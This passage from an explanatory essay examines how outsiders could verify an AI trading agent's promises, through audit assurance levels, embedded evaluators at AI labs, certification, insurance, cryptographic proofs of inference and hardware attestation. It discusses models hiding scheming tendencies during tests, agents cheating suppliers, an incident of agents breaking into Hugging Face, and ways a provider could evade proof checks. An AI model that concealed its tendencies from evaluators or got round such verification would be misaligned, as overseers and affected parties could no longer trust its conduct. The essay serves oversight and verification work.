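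The auditor and the company next agree in writing on what the auditor may see, how to protect it and who settles disputes. Auditors may have to work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops, much as a prospective buyer's lawyers examine a firm's secrets before a takeover. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as auditing standards for company accounts already allow.

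The auditor then gathers evidence and compares it with what the company has said. The auditor can repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check whether the model in the test room gives statistically similar answers to the one customers use. For the growers, an auditor might draw 200 past orders at random and trace each one from the agent's decision to the payment. The auditor could also run a copy of the whole system, including its instructions and surrounding code, with the market price set to 45 cents.

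The auditor's conclusion has to state how much they examined, how confident they are and which assumptions must stay true for the finding to hold. A company may correct factual errors in the draft but should have no influence over the verdict. Under the proposal, the board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, while outsiders, including the growers, may get a summary or a redacted version.

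A finding about an AI system can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change fastest most often. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, return after a new release or a serious incident, and leave software running to detect changes in settings or behaviour. A certificate would lapse automatically after a material change. This would help the growers with a promise that must hold for five years, provided someone tells them when the certificate lapses.

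### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell a three-week test from a three-year investigation. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can use | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
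| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Intentional concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, computing records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training |
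| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including weights, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

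The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to find fraud. An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying. At AAL-3, auditors should detect most concealment, and someone other than the audited company has to pay them. AAL-4 draws on arms treaty verification. Brundage and colleagues imagine using it to confirm that the United States and China are both keeping an agreement on AI safety.

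They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, such as any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

None of the levels comes with a false-pass rate, and the growers could not use a single figure because the rate depends on whether the company is trying to fool the auditor. An AAL-1 audit might catch most trading companies that had forgotten to enforce the price floor, but almost none that were selling the harvest data and had hidden the evidence. AAL-1 could be useful for the price floor, which the growers can partly check from their own payments. A company that broke the data promise would do so in secret,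 so that promise calls for something closer to AAL-3.

### What the AI companies agreed to in autumn 2026

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and worked under confidential contracts. A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave more access in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

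The case for placing auditors inside AI companies became stronger in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught such an incident because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs a model. Apollo Research concluded that catching these problems requires embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

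In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. All of this is voluntary, and there is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work, so a company could meet the hiring deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

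In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic believes evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

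Anthropic's loss of the veto is a real change. METR's staff wrote a review under the older terms, and it came out five days after the announcement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have stopped publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. They also worked only from Anthropic's own report.

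Redaction can still remove much of the evidence behind an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November with its main conclusions intact, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say which findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which a glossy summary wouldn't tell them, but they can't repeat METR's reasoning themselves.

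OpenAI took a more piecemeal approach. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four assessors with defined subjects, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies how neural networks work internally, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work.

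Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under a rule quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

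The nonprofit research lab Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning, past test transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

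Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee receives those results in full. If Transluce found that an unreleased model lied routinely, outsiders would have to rely on the committee to act.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but points out that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, and that these terms fall short of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also recommends more than the agreements provide: continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. By the criteria of Brundage and colleagues, Transluce's six weeks are close to AAL-1, while Apollo Research's four months, with access to training data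 and to the researchers who did the work, are nearer to AAL-2.

How auditors should be funded is also unsettled. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Each auditor therefore negotiates its terms with the company it will examine, which may affect its independence.

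The growers would learn something from these assessments if the trading agent ran on one of the assessed models. If the assessors found that a model had covertly undermined its own developer, the growers would have an excellent reason to reject it. A clean report would be much less useful to them, because the assessors examine how models behave toward the companies that train them. A model could fully obey its developer and the trading company while cheating the growers on the trading company's behalf.

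### Testing a developer's claims one by one

Apollo Research has proposed a way to make the results more definite. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it suggests that a developer should state its safety claims and that evaluators should then try to verify or falsify each one. A companion piece, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence about subversion, meaning any attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors:

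1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

Each claim needs different evidence. An evaluator can test the first against training data and rewards, and the third against records of what the model did, where a single clear counterexample is enough to falsify it. Evidence for one claim can also partly make up for gaps in the evidence for another. There is a serious possibility that a model would hide its tendencies during tests, but its conduct in daily use or its written reasoning might still reveal them.

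Nobody has applied this list to commercial promises, but it adapts easily. The trading company could claim that its agent's training never rewarded breaking an agreement, that testers could not tempt the agent to break one, that the agent has kept every agreement with suppliers so far, and that the company would notice if the agent reasoned about breaking one. The company could already support the claim about past agreements with its payment records, but it would need the model's developer to support the claim about training.

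Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies do not yet make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a model scores well on a test of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to do well on such tests. An auditor can therefore offer an informed opinion but has no agreed standard to audit against.

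Cotra's objection is strong for claims about losing control of AI and for any general claim that an agent is honest. It is much weaker for the price floor, which an accountant can check against the payment records. The institutional view is therefore strongest for narrow commercial promises, which the embedded evaluators of 2026 are not examining.

### Certificates, licences and insurance

An audit produces a report about a particular company, while certification compares a product or an organisation with a published standard and produces a mark that anyone can recognise. Certification can work without a legal requirement. Manufacturers pay for certification from Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, if customers avoid goods that lack it. The cooperative's bookkeeper could not assess a 90-page audit report but could easily look up whether a certificate was still valid.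 However, a certificate covers only the requirements in the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. If the trading company held a certificate for it, the growers would know that an outside body had found procedures for assigning responsibility and assessing risks, but not whether the agent had ever paid anyone 55 cents.

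**The EU AI Act.** Under the Act, a "conformity assessment" is the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and several kinds of police work. For most of these uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside bodies take part for some biometric systems, and for products such as many medical devices that already need an independent assessment. Buying fruit is not on the list, so the growers should expect no conformity assessment of the trading agent. Even an agent that screened job applicants could usually reach the European market on its provider's own assessment.

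The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that such agents run on. Brundage and colleagues found that the accompanying code of practice fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, a wider range than the California and New York laws they examined. But these rules mainly address severe and widespread harm, so they would have little bearing on a single broken supply contract.

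Other proposals would have governments license private, independent verification organisations to check AI systems against goals set by public authorities. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for auditors, with several tiers of accreditation and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit would write standards for the government to approve and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Private firms would do the audits, partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Licensing would spare the growers from having to judge auditors, which they are no better able to do than judge agents. It would also make a check of their price floor more trustworthy, but the growers would still need someone to order that check.

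Insurance could give the growers a simpler signal. Some insurers now exclude all harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of the 48 authors work, has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., 2026) argues that insuring AI agents on a large scale will require the industry to build shared infrastructure for pricing and managing fast-changing risks.

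Suppose an insurer agreed to pay the growers €600,000, their whole loss, if the trading agent broke its promise during the five years. If the insurer charged €60,000 for the policy and expected to cover its costs, it must have estimated the chance of a payout at below 10%. The bookkeeper could understand that estimate without knowing anything about AI, and the insurer would risk its own money if its inspectors were careless. Even if the estimate was wrong, the policy would make the deal worth signing as long as the insurer could pay.

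Insurers usually refuse to cover losses that a customer causes on purpose, though, so the policy might not cover a breach made on the trading company's instructions. The growers would also have to prove a breach, which is again much harder for the data promise than for the price floor.

### An audit of the promise itself

Nearly all these arrangements check a company's claims about its systems. Growers who want someone to examine what the agent promised them will probably have to arrange it themselves, and an AI audit is expensive for a cooperative. In the earlier example, 70% of agents keep their promises and a check wrongly passes 20% of the rest. The agent has a 76% chance of passing, and the check is worth about €104,000 to the growers before they know the result. An AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so it would make sense only if roughly three to six such cooperatives shared the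 bill, or if the trading company paid for it to win suppliers.

A narrower job would cost far less. Accountants already offer agreed-upon procedures, in which the client specifies the tests and the accountant reports the results without giving an overall opinion. The growers could insist on a contract clause letting their accountant compare every payment with the 60-cent floor, read the agent's current instructions and confirm after each model update that the pricing code still rejects lower offers. They should have the report addressed to them, because in many countries an auditor owes little to outsiders who rely on a report written for somebody else. The accountant could also list the recipients of the harvest data, but only those that appear in the company's own transfer records.

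## The case for cryptographic and machine-checked proofs

An accountant who checks the growers' payments relies on the trading company's records, and the growers have to trust the accountant. Supporters of cryptographic proofs think these proofs can do part of this job better. The trading company would attach a file to every order, and the bookkeeper's laptop would use it to confirm in under a minute that a model with a specific, fixed set of weights wrote the order. The growers would not need to know who made the file or whether that person was honest, because nobody could feasibly make a file that passed the check if the claim were false.

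Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic plan. A provider commits to a model once, then proves that each reply came from that model. This would expose model swaps like the resellers' and any tampering with the text in transit.

Such proofs would also fix a weakness in audits. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. With proofs, an auditor could sign a statement that the model behind a particular cryptographic commitment passed, and every later order would carry evidence that it came from that model. If the trading company updated its agent, it would have to publish a new cryptographic commitment, and the growers could ask for a new examination before shipping any more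 apples.

### Committing to weights without revealing them

A cryptographic commitment usually starts with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. The company cuts the weights into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one string is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last string its root, which changes if any weight changes.

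The company can later reveal one block along with the hashes that connect it to the root, about 30 of them if there are a billion blocks. Anyone can then recompute the root and see that the block was there from the start. If the weights are secret, the company also mixes random numbers into the blocks so that nobody can test guesses about the weights.

### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems work with equations in a finite field, which here means whole numbers with arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. If the prime is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which translates easily into these equations because it consists of sums of products, but functions such as exponentials don't translate as easily. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that for these functions, provers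 put all valid input-output pairs in a table and prove that every pair the model used appears there.

A proof system that does arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime can let a fraud through. With the prime 101, 55 − 60 becomes 96, so a careless check that "the price minus 60 is not negative" would accept 55 cents. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system of the same name that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves limits on every quantity so that none can wrap round. Solberg built forgeries that would have passed with looser limits, and Sable rejected them.

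Rounding causes a different problem because commercial models use floating-point numbers, and how these are rounded depends on the hardware and the order of additions. The same model can therefore give slightly different answers to the same prompt. Sable avoids this by replacing the model with a whole-number version in which every rounding step has one correct result. The provider has to serve that version to customers, and it is a little worse. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. On two newer models, the whole-number version lost at most 1.7 points on two common benchmarks. An auditor working for the growers should test the whole-number version, since the growers would be dealing with that one.

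### Sumcheck on four numbers

Suppose one step of the network multiplies the weights 2, 3, 4 and 5 by the inputs 1, 3, 2 and 4 and adds the results:

2×1 + 3×3 + 4×2 + 5×4 = 39.

A laptop can do this sum, but it cannot repeat the billions of multiplications behind one order. The sumcheck protocol, from the early 1990s, lets the laptop check a very long sum without adding up its terms.

The four positions have the labels (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula W(*a*,*b*) = 2 + 2*a* + *b* gives the weight at each position, and X(*a*,*b*) = 1 + *a* + 2*b* gives the input. Both formulas also have values at points that correspond to no position, such as *a* = 7, and the protocol uses these values. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101.

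1. The company claims that the total is 39.
2. It adds up the products over *b* only, which leaves a formula in *a*, and sends *g*(*a*) = 11 + 13*a* + 4*a*². The laptop checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 11 + 28 = 39.
3. The laptop picks a random value for *a*, say 7. Since *g*(7) = 298, which leaves 96, the company now has to show that the products at *a* = 7 add up to 96.
4. The company sends *h*(*b*) = 27 + 40*b* + 2*b*². The laptop checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 27 + 69 = 96.
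5. The laptop picks a random *b*, say 5, and finds that *h*(5) leaves 75. The only thing left to check is a single product, W(7,5) × X(7,5) = 21 × 18 = 378, which also leaves 75.

The laptop does not have the weights, so the company supplies the value 21 with a proof that it matches the cryptographic commitment. Provers make such proofs possible at any point by encoding the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them. Each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so any remaining claim about the inputs is checked against the previous layer. This continues back through the network to the prompt, which the laptop has.

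Now suppose the company claims 40. It cannot send the true *g*, because *g*(0) + *g*(1) is 39, so it has to send a different quadratic formula. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so a random choice among 101 values leaves the company with another false claim to defend at least 99 times in 101. Over both rounds, the chance that the false claim goes undetected is at most 4 in 101. Sable picks from about 2^124 values instead of 101. Doubling the number of terms in the sum adds only one round, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds.

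All this depends on the company not knowing the random values in advance. If it knew that the laptop would pick 7, it could send a false formula that happens to be right at 7. But the growers will not want to hold a live exchange with the company's computers for every order. Provers therefore calculate each challenge by hashing everything they have sent so far, a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The company cannot choose the hash, but it can alter a message slightly and try again in private as often as it likes. Designers have to make each attempt so unlikely to succeed that retrying is hopeless, and Solberg puts the chance for one attempt at about 2^−103, or one in 10^31. No auditor can offer the growers such a low false-pass rate, but it applies only to the claim that a certain model wrote a certain text.

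### What zero knowledge adds

In the small example, the laptop obtained W(7,5) = 21, which is a fact about the secret weights. Someone who collected enough such facts could solve for all the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits open models, whose weights are already public.

A zero-knowledge proof prevents this leak. In the example, the company would commit to a second, random sum and prove a mixture of the two, so the laptop would receive the coefficients 11, 13 and 4 only with random numbers added. The checks still work, but someone without the weights could have made up data that looks the same as what the laptop receives. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a tool that adds zero knowledge to one family of proof systems with only about 3% more computing.

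### What proofs cost in late 2026

In 2024 the best-known system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Early in 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. That spring, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues presented DeepProve, which could prove complete replies, but the models were tiny. It proved 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

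By November, two systems were far ahead of that. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things.

| System | Model | Proving time per 1,000 tokens | Size of one proof | Cost relative to running the model | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | About 390 seconds | Under 0.2 MB | Not reported | Yes |
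| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | About 23 seconds | 141 MB | 41–50 times | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use at a time | About 9 seconds | 19 MB | 72–94 times | Yes |

In Sable, a single graphics card generated a proof for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. A laptop-class processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds.

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and only has to be done once for about 16 million requests. The bookkeeper would download 6.5 MB at the start and one proof per request, and would wait about 20 seconds for each check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described a framework designed to support a model of this scale, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion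 parameters.

The growers would need to know what each proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text, according to Solberg. An optional setting checks every token of a reply with a looser test. Neither setting verifies the random choices models normally make among likely tokens, and a reply the company has cut short passes as complete. That could matter if the price floor was in the last line of a message. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply ends.

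Proofs take a lot of computation, mainly because the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion of these numbers. They won't fit in any ordinary machine's memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic on short numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic in a field.

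The trading company can afford proofs because it only has to prove its orders. Paying 50 times the normal cost for every chatbot reply would ruin most providers. Solberg estimates that a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices, so proving 200 orders a year would cost about $13. A stronger commercial model would cost more, and the company would have to serve it in integer form. Even so, the proofs would cost far less than the most limited kind of AI audit, which costs $300,000 or more but covers much more than who wrote an order.

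### Checking a sample instead of everything

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, tries to avoid both the expense and the whole-number model. The provider runs its usual model on its usual software and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, the rule for choosing tokens and any hidden instructions. After each reply, it commits to a record of the intermediate results. A hash of that record is used to select random pieces of the computation, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that each piece is correct to within normal rounding error.

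Including the hidden instructions in the commitment helps the growers, because if the company added a sentence on certain days telling the agent to ignore the price floor, the instructions would no longer match the commitment.

The security argument is simple arithmetic. If half of the computation is bad, a random piece has a one in two chance of being good, and 105 random pieces are all good with a chance of 2^−105. A cheating provider can retry in private, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts, about 18 billion billion. The chance that at least one succeeds is then at most

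2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41,

or about one in two trillion. FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in all.

This guarantee applies only to frauds that affect at least half of the work or tokens. Song states that the system tolerates a provider that skips just under half of the work in a pool, or replaces just under half of the tokens, on every reply. The samples would catch many smaller frauds on the first try, but a provider can keep retrying until one gets through. If 10% of the work is bad, about one attempt in 64,000 passes, and a computer can make that many. Song chose the threshold with money-saving frauds in mind. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation bad, and 105 samples are more than enough to catch it.

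The growers worry instead that the company will change a price. In an order of 500 tokens the price may be a single token, so changing 60 to 55 alters only 0.2% of the text. If the 105 samples fall on tokens at random, they all miss the altered one about 81% of the time, and the company would probably succeed on its first attempt. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much computation to prove. That still would not protect one token in 500, so the company has to prove every token to protect a price.

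Song lists this gap among the system's non-goals, as "small tampering with output tokens or nudging of sampling after full compute was paid". Song also excludes a model that shortens its own reasoning and "the truth of external tool outputs", so every proof would pass even if the company fed its agent a false market report. The remaining exclusions are frauds that save computing. One is a contrived trick that blanks out the early part of a prompt partway through the network, which Song estimates could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt. Another is leaving out parts of the calculation whose effect is smaller than rounding error, which could save a third or more of the computing on very long prompts.

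The prototype is also much smaller than FlashProve so far. It took 450 seconds to prove sampled parts of a reply from a model with 600 million parameters, using 153 samples. The random seed came from outside, which makes private retrying harder.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs even less computation because it checks only a single path through the network. The provider commits to every intermediate value. The checker picks one output at random, recalculates it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the process back to the prompt. The researchers first tried checking isolated values, but a false computation usually went wrong only in the late layers, so most random checks found correct values. Following a path takes the provider milliseconds instead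 of minutes, but it reveals part of the model and is mainly meant to detect a substitute that behaves quite differently.

Anchuri and colleagues recommend their method where customers send many requests and cheats face penalties. Suppose a lightweight check caught a false order only 5% of the time. A company that cheated on all 200 orders in a year would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of escaping detection, but one that cheated only once, in the week the market collapsed, would escape 95% of the time.

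### Proofs about training

A proof that a certain model wrote an order does not help much if nobody knows anything about that model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a way to prove facts about a finished model while its weights stay secret:

1. The auditor announces how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor then chooses the test material.
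4. The developer proves what the committed model scores on it.

The developer commits to the model's weights before seeing the test, so it cannot train the model on it. The growers' auditor could write fifty market reports with prices around 45 cents and send them after the company had committed to its weights. Anyone could then verify the score, including growers who had never met the auditor, but a good score would not guarantee how the model would behave in the real collapse.

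Liang and colleagues have so far timed the main operations, but not a complete proof. On 512 tokens, those operations took 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second.

The proof does not cover how the model was trained, so it would not show whether the developer had ever rewarded the model for breaking agreements. Proving the training is much harder, because every step adds computation that the proof must cover. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove one step of light retraining, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. A company could use a similar system to show that a new version of its agent differs from the old one only by a declared update, if the update was short.

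In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) believe that proofs could eventually cover the training of the largest models. Their design commits to intermediate results while training runs and proves selected steps. They estimate that a working demonstration is about 36 months away and would slow training by less than 10%, but list thirteen unsolved problems.

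### Proofs about actions and programs

For the price floor, the growers may not care which model wrote an order, as long as the payment is right. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent's action carry a proof that it complies with an agreed policy. A signature shows who sent an order, and a log helps people work out afterwards what went wrong. The certificate would arrive before the action, so the growers' software could refuse any order without one.

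Gabbay translates each condition into a formula that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive otherwise. "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)². "A and B" becomes the sum of their formulas, and "A or B" becomes the product. A limit such as "at least 60" counts as 0 if the number meets it and 1 otherwise. The company adds up the formulas for every delivery to cover a whole season.

For a delivery of 1,000 kilos at 60 cents, the company should pay 60,000 cents. If it does, the formula gives (60,000 − 1,000 × 60)² + 0 = 0. If it enters 60 cents but pays only 55,000, the result is 25 million. If it enters 55 cents and pays accordingly, the limit term adds 1. No term is ever negative, so an overpayment elsewhere cannot cancel the shortfall, and the season's total is zero only if every delivery complied. Sumcheck is good at proving totals like this. With zero knowledge added, the company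 could show each grower that it had paid every contracted supplier at least the floor without disclosing what the others received. Each grower would check the entry for their own fruit against their bank statement.

Gabbay compares the idea to proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A program's author attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof before running the program. The recipient does not have to trust the author or understand the program.

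A machine-checked proof would suit the growers very well, because ordinary code around the neural network can enforce the price floor. A programmer could prove that the payment program sends no contracted order below 60 cents, whatever text the model produces. The proof would hold whether or not the model is honest, and would still hold if the model were replaced, so nobody would have to interpret any weights.

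Until recently, such proofs took so much work that hardly anyone wrote them. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and programming. AI models have changed this. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,053 lines of very fast machine-level code for a children's counting game, along with a theorem that covers every byte the program prints. Such code is extremely hard for people to check by reading, but Gopinathan could rely on the proof assistant Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules.

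### What a person still has to read

As Langley puts it, once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. Mathematicians and programmers already delegate verification on this basis. To accept the results of Duclaux and colleagues about program games, for example, readers have to read the theorems but not the AI-written proofs, which a proof checker has verified.

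The growers could let the trading company's own agent write the formal proof. Lean does not come from the agent, and it would reject the proof if the agent made a mistake or tried to cheat. This answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to relying on tools that an AI supplies.

The people who build proof systems use Lean in the same way. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one meant for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and the code that runs, and Anthropic does not promise that all three match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them, so the team published a visual guide. Song lists similar gaps in FlashProve-Next, whose Lean files contain 696 definitions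 and theorems but have no machine-checked link yet to the program that builds the equations.

Gabbay gives the same warning about policies. A certificate shows that an action meets the specification, which may itself be wrong. The growers might receive this theorem: "For every order this program sends to a supplier on the contract list, the price field is at least 60." Lean could accept the proof and the growers could still lose money. The price field might be in tenths of a cent. The company might take a grower off the list in a bad year, or pay 60 cents and then deduct 8 as a handling fee. It might also send some orders through another program.

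None of these tricks requires skill with neural networks, and a lawyer who knows the fruit trade would probably spot the handling fee before a cryptographer would. The growers should therefore have their own lawyer and programmer write the statement, and leave the company to prove it.

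## The case for hardware that attests to the code it runs

Even if the growers' lawyer and programmer write the right theorem and the trading company proves it, the company could still run a different program. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a proof about code covers a fixed text and does not show that the program now running matches that text.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which code the enclave is running. Allen and colleagues see this as a substitute for promising to run certain code verbatim. It would assure AI agents that the program they read is the one the other side runs, which the program games take for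 granted. The growers could use the same attestation, because they could check it without understanding neural networks.

### From a hash to a signature

An attested order could work like this:

1. The trading company loads its pricing program into an enclave. The processor hashes the code and its starting data. Engineers call the result the measurement.
2. The growers' laptop sends a request with a fresh random number. The program writes an order, then hashes the request, the random number and the order together.
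3. The hardware puts the measurement and this second hash into one document and signs it with a secret key. A chain of certificates connects the key to the chip's maker.
4. The laptop checks the signature and the certificates. It compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects, and the second hash with the order it received.

The random number prevents the company from reusing an old attestation. Intel also lists a check that the chip's security components are at the required version.

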